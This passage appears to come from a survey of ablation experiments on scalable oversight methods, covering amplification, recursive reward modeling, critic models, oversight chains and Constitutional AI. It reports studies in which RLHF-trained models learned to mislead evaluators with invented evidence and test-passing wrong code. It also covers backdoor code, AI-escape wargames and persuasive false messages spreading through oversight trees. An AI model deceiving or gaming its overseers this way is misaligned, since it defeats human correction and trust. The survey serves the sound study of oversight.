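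A developer could separate these explanations by training Bob until he stops improving, about a quarter of the way through the run, and then freezing him while Alice continues to train. If her accuracy held up, Bob would have needed to be skilled but not to keep adapting. If it fell as she learned to get around him, the protection would depend on Bob continuing to adapt. The preliminary runs do not distinguish between these explanations, and Kenton and colleagues give no accuracy figures for those runs.

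## Amplification with decomposition or distillation removed

An experimenter could remove the human, the decomposition or the distillation from amplification, which, unlike debate, has no opponent to remove or freeze. Nobody appears to have trained a complete system and then retrained it with each part missing. But every published experiment leaves something out, so they can be compared with each other.

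### What remains without each part

Without decomposition, the official reads the transit report and gives a verdict, and the model learns to imitate such verdicts, which is ordinary imitation of one person. If the official can't judge a hundred pages well, the model learns the official's mistakes too.

Without distillation, amplification is a tree of questions that people must answer. Suppose each question needs five subquestions and the tree extends four levels below the top. It then has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions. At 15 minutes per question, one verdict takes 195 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. A fifth level would raise this to nearly half a year. An existing model could answer the lower questions instead, as in most recent systems, but unless the model learns from the results, the next verdict will take just as much work.

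Without the human, the model splits the questions, answers them and trains on its own answers. It could still become more capable, because several calls to a model may do better than one. But nothing in the training would define a good answer, since Christiano and colleagues meant the goal to come from the human. A model that gave too little weight to poor districts at the start would keep training itself to do so.

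Amplification is supposed to be safe because a human exercises judgment at every node, and capable because the human can decompose questions and use helpers. Distillation reduces the compute it needs but could make it less safe, since the finished model may reach its answers in ways that no human approved.

### Algorithms with the decomposition supplied

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, a rule shuffles 64 elements, and the model has to predict where an element ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find its position after 2k shuffles, one can ask where it is after k shuffles, then ask where another k shuffles would take it from there. A hand-written program took the human's role and split the questions this way. The program could answer questions about two or three shuffles without help. Once the model had learned to answer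 those, the program could use it to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63. Without the model's help, the program could not have produced training answers for more than three shuffles.

The experiment compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast, with about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Like the RLVR runs in the debate experiments, the supervised runs are a benchmark and do not isolate the effect of any part of amplification.

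Distillation cost some accuracy. The model was always less accurate than the combination of program and helpers that it was imitating.

Besides splitting questions, the program also checked suggested answers. When it looked for the shortest route through a network, it compared two suggestions for the first step and rejected any that did not connect to the starting point. A human in its place would have to think of such checks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

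EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, compared GPT-3's answers to nested arithmetic problems with and without intermediate steps. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66 percent of the time when it worked in steps and 15 percent when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17 and 2 percent. Splitting the problem into steps helped at every level, but the final answer was right only when every step was right.

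### People who see only one piece

The nonprofit research lab Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims backed by their own quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge rated one step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

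| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, rated separately | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The quotations account for most of the improvement. Splitting the argument into subclaims added four points, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. Ought had also chosen the rule for combining the ratings separately for each row, after seeing the results. Three other settings gave accuracies between 55 and 67 percent for the split arguments.

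The mistakes show what information is lost when the task is split up. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. The review made their age clear through details, such as one being a college graduate, but these were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. Judges who saw only the quotations could not know what was missing.

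Programmers had similar trouble in a relay experiment. Each worked on a difficult problem for a few minutes, then left notes in a shared document for the next person. One participant recalled that people spent their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

Both experiments tested decomposition without distillation. The helpers were people, and they did not improve from one round to the next as helpers in amplification are supposed to.

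### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized the passages, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two. They took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took.

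The best model's summaries were still much worse on average than human-written ones, although more than 5 percent scored 6 out of 7. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level because errors from every level accumulated.

The study compared imitation with reinforcement learning in a controlled test on single passages. A model trained on 10,000 sample summaries and about as many comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 sample summaries. Comparing summaries also took people only a third as long as writing them. These results are a difficulty for amplification, whose safety argument relies on the model imitating people instead of seeking their approval. Rewarding the model for preferred summaries improved it but also created a risk of reward hacking. Wu and colleagues did not test for this, though they noticed that the model came to favor summaries that began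 by stating that someone "reflects". Partly for this reason, they restarted later training from the imitation model.

Wu and colleagues also compared training on the whole tree with training on only its first branch, which consisted of 10 to 13 passages and one summary of their summaries. The two resulting models summarized whole books about equally well. The last model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before it. They suggested several causes, including poor lower-level summaries that made the higher ones hard to judge, but could not rule out a programming error.

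Human feedback on the upper levels therefore brought no measurable benefit. But the tasks in this tree were all nearly the same, so a model that could summarize one group of summaries could probably summarize another. In the transit example, the official weighs costs against service to poor districts only near the top of the tree. A model trained only on lower questions, such as whether a sum is correct, would have no examples of that judgment to learn from.

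Evaluating each summary separately also did not ensure that the summary of the whole book was correct. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Evaluators compared each higher-level summary with the summaries it was based on, not with the book, so one that repeated the error would have looked accurate.

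Wu and colleagues left out distillation because their models could not take in a whole book at once. As a result, a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down the tree of summaries to the original passage, which would be impossible if a distilled model had produced the summary in one step.

### Removing recursion from newer models

In 2025, researchers could test decomposition on much stronger models without training them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model writes code to search and divide the text, and the code can call a model on any piece. The researchers removed these calls but kept the storage and the code. The results with GPT-5, in percent or points out of 100, were:

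| Version | Code repository | 1,000 documents | Long list | Pairs from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| External text, no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from storing the text externally, since much of it was too long for GPT-5 to read at once. The calls mattered more on the lists, where the model had to classify almost every entry by its meaning. Without the calls, it sometimes had to rely on keywords.

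Recursion could also make results worse. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, removing the calls raised the score on the code task from 56 to 66. Going from one level of calls to three lowered the score on the long list from 48 to 32, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to programming errors that spread through the calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers and a steep rise in generated text.

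Who chooses the decomposition also matters. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent alone, 50.6 percent when it chose how to split them, and 65.6 percent when the researchers gave it hints on how to split them. On the mathematics problems in the set, its own splitting lowered the score from 26.0 to 5.6 percent, while the hints raised it to 32.0 percent. The way people divide a task can therefore improve capability as well as serve its intended role in safety.

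### A million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues separated decomposition from voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose a single move. The system repeated the call until one move was k votes ahead of every other.

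Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong move. If the calls err independently, the probability of completing s moves without an error is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>]<sup>−s</sup>.

With p = 0.999 and no voting (k = 1), the chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero. Requiring a two-vote lead raises it to about 35 percent, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9 percent. The real system required a three-vote lead and made no mistakes.

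Voting without decomposition would not work either. If each call produced 10,000 moves, only about one call in 22,000 would be flawless, so two calls would hardly ever agree on a correct sequence. The system therefore needs both parts here, though this conclusion comes from the formula and not from separate runs of the whole puzzle. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the system similarly, with decomposition making the long series of steps manageable and voting verifying each step.

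A third part of the system dealt with errors shared across calls by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every prompt contained the winning strategy and each move had one correct answer that a program could match across calls. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution, not of the insight needed to find a strategy. The official would need that insight just to decide which questions to ask about the transit report.

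### Can people split problems at all?

In 2022, an alignment researcher argued that everyday experience is evidence against amplification. Companies constantly try to divide intellectual work among people and often do it badly, because coordination is hard and bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow. A business owner who knows the law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because neither of them fully understands what the other knows. Examples of problems that split well, such as factory production, do not answer this objection, because amplification has to split nearly every problem it meets, and a single part that people cannot split may prevent the whole problem from being solved.

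An engineer added an example from product design, where ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other. The best fix for a laser problem may be a software change, which a specialist who sees only the laser would not think of. A hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would probably fail.

Defenders replied that copies of one model, unlike employees, have no careers or departments to protect, and that a developer can work out a good procedure once and use it for every copy. The researcher answered that startups with about 20 well-meaning employees still have coordination problems. The researcher agreed that a good procedure could be reused, but said that it should then be central to the proposal and that people should test it now.

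Another reply was that each round of distillation produces a stronger model, so the helpers near the top of the tree can be far more capable than those at the bottom. This answers part of the objection, since the people in an office don't become more capable this way. But it makes the case for amplification depend on distillation, and only one of these experiments repeatedly distilled a decomposition, using small algorithmic tasks.

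The case for decomposition has also changed because models can now read longer texts. Wu and colleagues had to split up novels because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens. GPT-5 can take in 272,000, enough for most novels. The results on lists show that splitting still helped GPT-5 with texts it could read in full, but a model that handles long texts better will need it less.

People still can't read a novel in a few minutes, so splitting the task for their benefit remains useful even when the model no longer needs it. A helper that has read all of *Pride and Prejudice* could point out that the character was asked to dance and show the evaluator the lines that prove it. Wu and colleagues wanted evaluators to be able to consult the original text when the summaries were confusing, but their models' short memory was one of the obstacles.

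### Accuracy is not safety

All these experiments measured accuracy or quality. None tested whether a model trained by amplification is more honest than one trained another way, or whether distillation preserves the human's values.

The experiments also replaced much of the human's role, which was supposed to provide the safety. Christiano and colleagues used a program to split the questions, and Wu and colleagues used one to divide the books. In the newer systems, the model splits the task or the researchers fix the steps in advance. Ought had people make the judgments but did not train a model on them.

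Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps should make AI systems safer, though they did not test this. They say an agent that sees only one step is easier to confine and audit, and independent agents have less opportunity to collude. However, an agent that sees only one step cannot recognize a harmful plan if that step looks harmless. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies an extreme form of this separation, in which each call sees only its own subproblem and returns only the answer. A human supervising the parent call would then be unable to examine the reasoning behind that answer.

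The researcher who criticized amplification in 2022 also described a danger that can arise even if no model is dishonest. A helper deep in the tree might ignore its question and return an alarming message with a persuasive argument. If people at each level pass on whatever seems most important, a large tree will select for persuasive messages, true or not, and human judgment at every node would help spread the false ones.

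*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies two further obstacles to oversight based on decomposition. The small tasks still require judgment, and existing methods cannot combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Suppose the official is 80 percent confident in the passenger forecast and 80 percent confident in the cost estimate. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 64 percent. If both are right exactly when the same population forecast is right, it is 80 percent. The official cannot tell which figure applies by looking at the two answers separately.

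Researchers could measure safety more directly by planting a dishonest helper that understates the cost of one transit line. They could count how often the human notices and check whether the distilled model learns to understate costs itself. Repeating the test with a model in place of the human, and again without splitting the task, would show how much protection each part provides.

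## Recursive reward modeling with the assistance or the recursion removed

In recursive reward modeling, a person scores an agent's work with the help of an agent trained earlier. If an experimenter removed only the recursion, the first assistant would keep helping while the agents under evaluation grew stronger. Removing the assistance also removes the recursion. The person then scores everything alone, and the scheme becomes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

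### Evaluators without help

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people who check a model's work alone. They trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from models of human judgments. The second model's reward depended on whether its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs mostly write a few simple tests.

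People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question about a story, too little time to read the whole story carefully, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
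| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. The model that answered questions learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The model that wrote programs produced wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program failed almost three quarters of the full set of tests.

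When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The experiment shows why evaluators might need an assistant, but it didn't test whether one would help, because none of them had one.

### Help with finding flaws

Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had measured how much an assistant helps people find flaws (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They trained a model to summarize particular aspects of a text and to criticize such summaries. Labelers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or after seeing eight critiques by the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect.

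Labelers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 percent without them. They did not seem to be accepting bad critiques, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the labelers' criticisms valid in both cases (71 and 73 percent). The critiques also lowered the ratings that a reward model would learn from. The average rating of the model's own summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

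Even with the critic's help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The critic had learned by imitating people from the same pool of labelers, so it was unlikely to raise a criticism that none of them would have thought of. The task was also fairly easy, taking a person ten minutes at most. An assistant that makes people more thorough on such a task might not help them judge work they don't understand.

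An assistant is also less useful if it can detect a flaw but not explain it. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the scores pick better answers than the critiques do, the model may detect flaws that it doesn't state.

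The scores did better on summaries and on a logic task, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, larger models did not narrow the gap. Some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws, because a score can also rely on clues such as a writing style common in poor answers. In the transit example, with such a gap, the official's assistant would rate the report as probably wrong but couldn't identify which figure to check, so the official would have to trust the rating or ignore it.

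### Code review by people, a critic, or both

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for its users. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF instead of imitation. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, recorded their changes, and ranked critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them. Leaving the altered code out of training made the critic much worse. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, which probably made the reward less reliable.

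The researchers compared contractors working alone, the critic alone, and contractors who started from the critic's comments. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. On code with bugs that earlier reviewers had found, contractors with the critic wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors alone, but no more thorough than those the critic wrote alone.

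The contractors helped by reducing false alarms. The critic alone invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did, and the teams fell in between. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added new ones, so a team will probably miss any bug that the critic misses.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that it warranted a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of the answers rated flawless. The critic had picked out suspicious answers in the first case, so the difference does not measure only how much a critique helps the reviewer.

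None of this shows that assistance produces a better model. The researchers thought the ideal test would be to train the code-writing model twice, once on ratings by assisted contractors and once on ratings by unassisted ones, but this was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that this could fail because a critic may remove some human biases and add its own, which the model can learn to exploit if they are consistent.

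### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues let people question a language model before answering difficult multiple-choice questions. The people did better with the model than either they or the model did alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model was part of the reason. The result seemed to show that even ordinary conversation can help people oversee a model.

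Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for one of the two sets of questions, MMLU, which tests factual knowledge. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of any group of questions, this strategy is right on a share

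k + (1 − k)m.

The pair therefore beats the model alone by k(1 − m). With k = 0.3 and m = 0.7, the pair is right 79 percent of the time and the model alone 70 percent. With m = 0.98, the advantage shrinks to 0.6 percentage points. If the model knows everything the person knows, the advantage disappears. This strategy provides no oversight on the questions where the person needs oversight to work.

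The conversations fit this explanation. People sent the model fewer messages before right answers (4.5 on average) than before wrong ones (5.6), and they were most accurate when they asked nothing. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. But people probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model was useless.

The explanation also doesn't cover the other set, QuALITY, where people had five minutes and could not read the whole story. They had little knowledge of their own to contribute, and Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy on those questions. People may have gained something from those conversations.

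### Two tests with less outside knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on topics that few people know: surgery, contract law, evidence law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them, and could then change their answers. Every question had two possible answers, and the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent, significantly below the 75 percent they would have reached by always accepting the model's initial answer.

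Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or combined what they learned from different questions, the sort of oversight Bowman and colleagues had hoped for. However, the overall accuracy implies that participants also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

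Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer. Their accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent in the other half, but the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement. Those who read the arguments did significantly better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The arguments also made participants follow the model less in general, and the experiment did not show that they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. General skepticism helps when a model is often wrong, but it lowers accuracy when the model is nearly always right.

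In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each assessed 48 answers by GPT-4, three quarters of which were again correct. They researched each question online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also received six research suggestions from GPT-4. Freelancers judged the answers correctly 73 percent of the time with the suggestions and 74 percent without them.

After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for its answer. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The suggestions did little to correct it. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39 percent of its suggestions would lead a layperson toward the right answer.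 An assistant that made a mistake may be unable to direct someone to the evidence that would reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues cite a similar finding from fact-checking, that a model's explanations made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight procedure than with open consultancy by a frontier model. Their own procedures were simple, though, so the result is weak evidence about full debates or assistants trained to find flaws.

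### Is a critique of a critique easier to judge?

The recursion is supposed to help when the person can't judge the assistant's work either. The official might not understand a critique of the transit report's passenger forecast, but a second assistant could point out that the critique relies on outdated figures. This works only if each further step is easier to judge than the one before.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) began by testing this with people in every role. One group answered exam questions. A second group compared two of these answers and gave their own answer with reasons, which counted as a critique. A third group read two critiques and the original answers before giving an answer.

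Since a critique of critiques uses two answers, two critiques and one final judgment, it takes about five times the effort of a single answer. The researchers therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort. The table gives accuracy in percent on 64 questions per exam, using whichever vote did better, among answers or among critiques:

| Exam | Single answer | Best vote | Critique of critiques |
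|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The critique of critiques improved on a single answer by 12 to 24 points but on the best vote by at most 4, which is fewer than three questions at 1.6 points each. A third level, tested on two exams, beat the best vote by 2.6 and 3.9 points. People usually became faster and more confident at higher levels, though confidence is weak evidence given the experiments by Recchia and colleagues.

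In the second test, Qwen2.5 models of two sizes wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged only the last step. The exams were harder, and the models answered them better than the people did (accuracy in percent):

| Exam and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person judges answers | Person judges critiques | Person judges critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
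| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people two of the model's answers to compare. On average, people were right 62.1 percent of the time when they judged answers, 64.5 percent when they judged critiques, and 64.1 percent at the last level. The models' critiques of critiques were right 61.9 percent of the time, so a person who accepted one without judging it would have done almost as well. The results don't include a comparison with an equal-effort vote, and nobody had trained the models to mislead the judge.

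When models took every role, further critiques mostly repeated what the earlier ones had agreed on. Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 98 percent of the time when both answers were right and 1 percent of the time when both were wrong. When only one was right, it gave the right answer 56 percent of the time at the first level and 52 percent at the third. A recursion that relied on these models would add steps without correcting many errors.

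### Chains of overseers

Another way to study the recursion is to calculate how long a chain of overseers should be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, consider a trusted model that oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

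1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>).

Extra levels make each contest more even, but the overseer must win all of them. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and every point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in either role. The chance that the whole chain succeeds then depends on how much the game favors an overseer over an equally capable opponent:

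| Levels | Overseer favored by 400 points | Neither side favored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

If the game favors the overseer enough, a second level helps, but a fourth adds more chances to fail than it removes. If neither side has an advantage, a single level is best.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings for four games by having language models play them. They then calculated the chance of success with the best number of levels when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

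| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate is much less of an exception than it looks, because a judge guessing at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, judges with greater general ability judged better, and more capable debaters were not harder to judge.

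Adding levels of oversight helps most when overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do, as in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. In those three tasks, the best number of levels rises with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more, so a second level helped only for a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, a single level was best, so adding recursion can make oversight worse on some tasks.

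But Engels and colleagues did not run these chains. They multiplied results from single games, which assumes that a model defeated in one game can be trusted to oversee the next. In recursive reward modeling, that would hold only if winning meant that training had made the new agent reliable. A mistake that the first overseer misses could also make later mistakes more likely, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves this out.

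### Weak critics that guide a stronger model

In recursive reward modeling, the assistant is usually weaker than the agent whose work it helps to judge. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* whether a weak model can still give useful criticism when it can't judge the answer reliably. The strong model answers, the weak one comments, and the strong one revises. The comment doesn't have to contain the solution, and pointing out a missing condition may be enough.

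Criticism from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems from 71.7 to 75 percent, a gain of two problems. With a pair of Phi-4 models, accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on an instruction-following test and from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on difficult science questions.

The experiment lacks the most direct ablation, in which the strong model revises its answer without any criticism. Jin and colleagues also tried reusing the most harmful critiques, picked where possible from cases in which a right answer had become wrong. Even these raised accuracy on the instruction-following test to 68.3 percent, so much of the gain there may have come from getting a second attempt. Saunders and colleagues tested revision without a critique in 2022. When their model wrote eight such revisions and kept the one it rated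 best, the result was possibly better than revising with critiques.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. A copy that could see the criticism acted as teacher, and the model learned to match the teacher's predictions without seeing it. Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6 percent to as much as 68.7 percent. On science questions it rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 percent, then fell to 39.3 percent by the end.

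The training kept a critique only if the revised answer passed a correctness check. That check may have provided much of the useful supervision. An official who could run the same check on a revised transit report would hardly need the critic.

### Nobody appears to have run the complete scheme

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with an assistant's help, used that agent to help train a stronger one, and compared the result with training without the assistance or the recursion. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues listed a possible next step as training on assisted evaluations, and then training assistants that help train other assistants. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues called their critic only the first step of recursive reward modeling and said they did not know when a second step would be appropriate.

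The book summarization work by Wu and colleagues comes closest, and Saunders and colleagues count it as a variant of recursive reward modeling. The model's lower-level summaries helped people judge its higher-level ones. But Wu and colleagues did not train a second model on the judgments of people who had read the book.

Separating the effect of assistance from that of recursion would take at least three versions of the same training. In one, people would evaluate every agent without help. In another, the first assistant would help them throughout, and in the third, each new agent would replace the previous assistant. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of assistance, and the difference between the last two that of recursion. The debate runs by Kenton and colleagues resemble the first comparison, except that the judge was a model and the critic was rewarded for winning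 instead of for helping. For the second comparison, there is so far only the calculation by Engels and colleagues and the exam questions of Wen, Lou and colleagues, neither of which involved training an agent.

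## Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment with stages removed

Anthropic has run Constitutional AI from beginning to end, and OpenAI has done the same with deliberative alignment, so researchers can study which parts work. In both methods, people write down how a model should behave, and models do most of the supervising. The main aim is to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. People can usually tell whether an answer would help a burglar, so success at this is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on work people can't check, like the transit report.

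### Critique, revision and AI feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not harmless. The process had five steps:

1. The model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as one for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. It criticizes its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times.
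3. A new model learns from the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
5. These choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning trains the new model to score well on it.

People supplied judgments of helpfulness for the reward model, but no judgments of harm. The third step is a form of distillation.

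Bai and colleagues tried having the model rewrite its answers without critiquing them first. They scored rewrites made with and without critiques using a reward model trained on human judgments of harm. Critiques improved small models' rewrites but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its rewrites were generally less harmful than the original answers. One likely reason is that the request for a rewrite already listed what to remove, such as dangerous or illegal content. The researchers kept the critiques because critiquing might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms. The test compared only the rewrites, not models trained on them.

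The number of principles had no significant effect on the harm scores of the rewritten answers either. Many of the 16 principles were similar, so one could often replace another. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, which would give the model more options to explore during reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. In the fourth step, using different principles for different comparisons did seem to make the reward model more robust.

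Constitutional AI also let the feedback model reason before choosing an answer. On 438 test comparisons, this made large models considerably better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. But the model trained on the reasoned choices was only slightly less harmful than the one trained on choices made without reasoning, and it was slightly less helpful. Reasoning also made the feedback model overconfident, with probabilities near 0 or 1, which taught the model trained on its choices to give extreme responses. Constitutional AI therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. The two trained models also relied on different feedback models, so even the small difference between them may not come from the reasoning.

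Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation. The supervised stage (the first three steps) produced a model that was less harmful than the purely helpful one, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional model was less harmful than both of those comparison models. The comparison with human feedback was somewhat unfair because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the people who made the older judgments had probably rewarded evasion.

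The main comparison included no model trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback but without the supervised stage, so it can't show whether that stage was necessary. Too much reinforcement learning made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases to its answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for."

### A better critic or a better teacher

The benefit of AI feedback depends on what the model learned beforehand. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied this in models trained to follow instructions, not to be safe. At the time, developers of open models often used answers from GPT-3.5 for the supervised stage and preferences from the stronger GPT-4 for the feedback stage. The feedback stage seemed very useful, in some cases raising a model's win rate against an older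 model by more than 10 percentage points.

The researchers then used GPT-4 to write the answers for the supervised stage and skipped the feedback. For every base model they tried, the resulting models did at least as well as those trained on GPT-3.5's answers and GPT-4's feedback. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The feedback had therefore looked indispensable because the answers usually came from a weaker model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also graded the final answers, which should have favored the models trained on its preferences.

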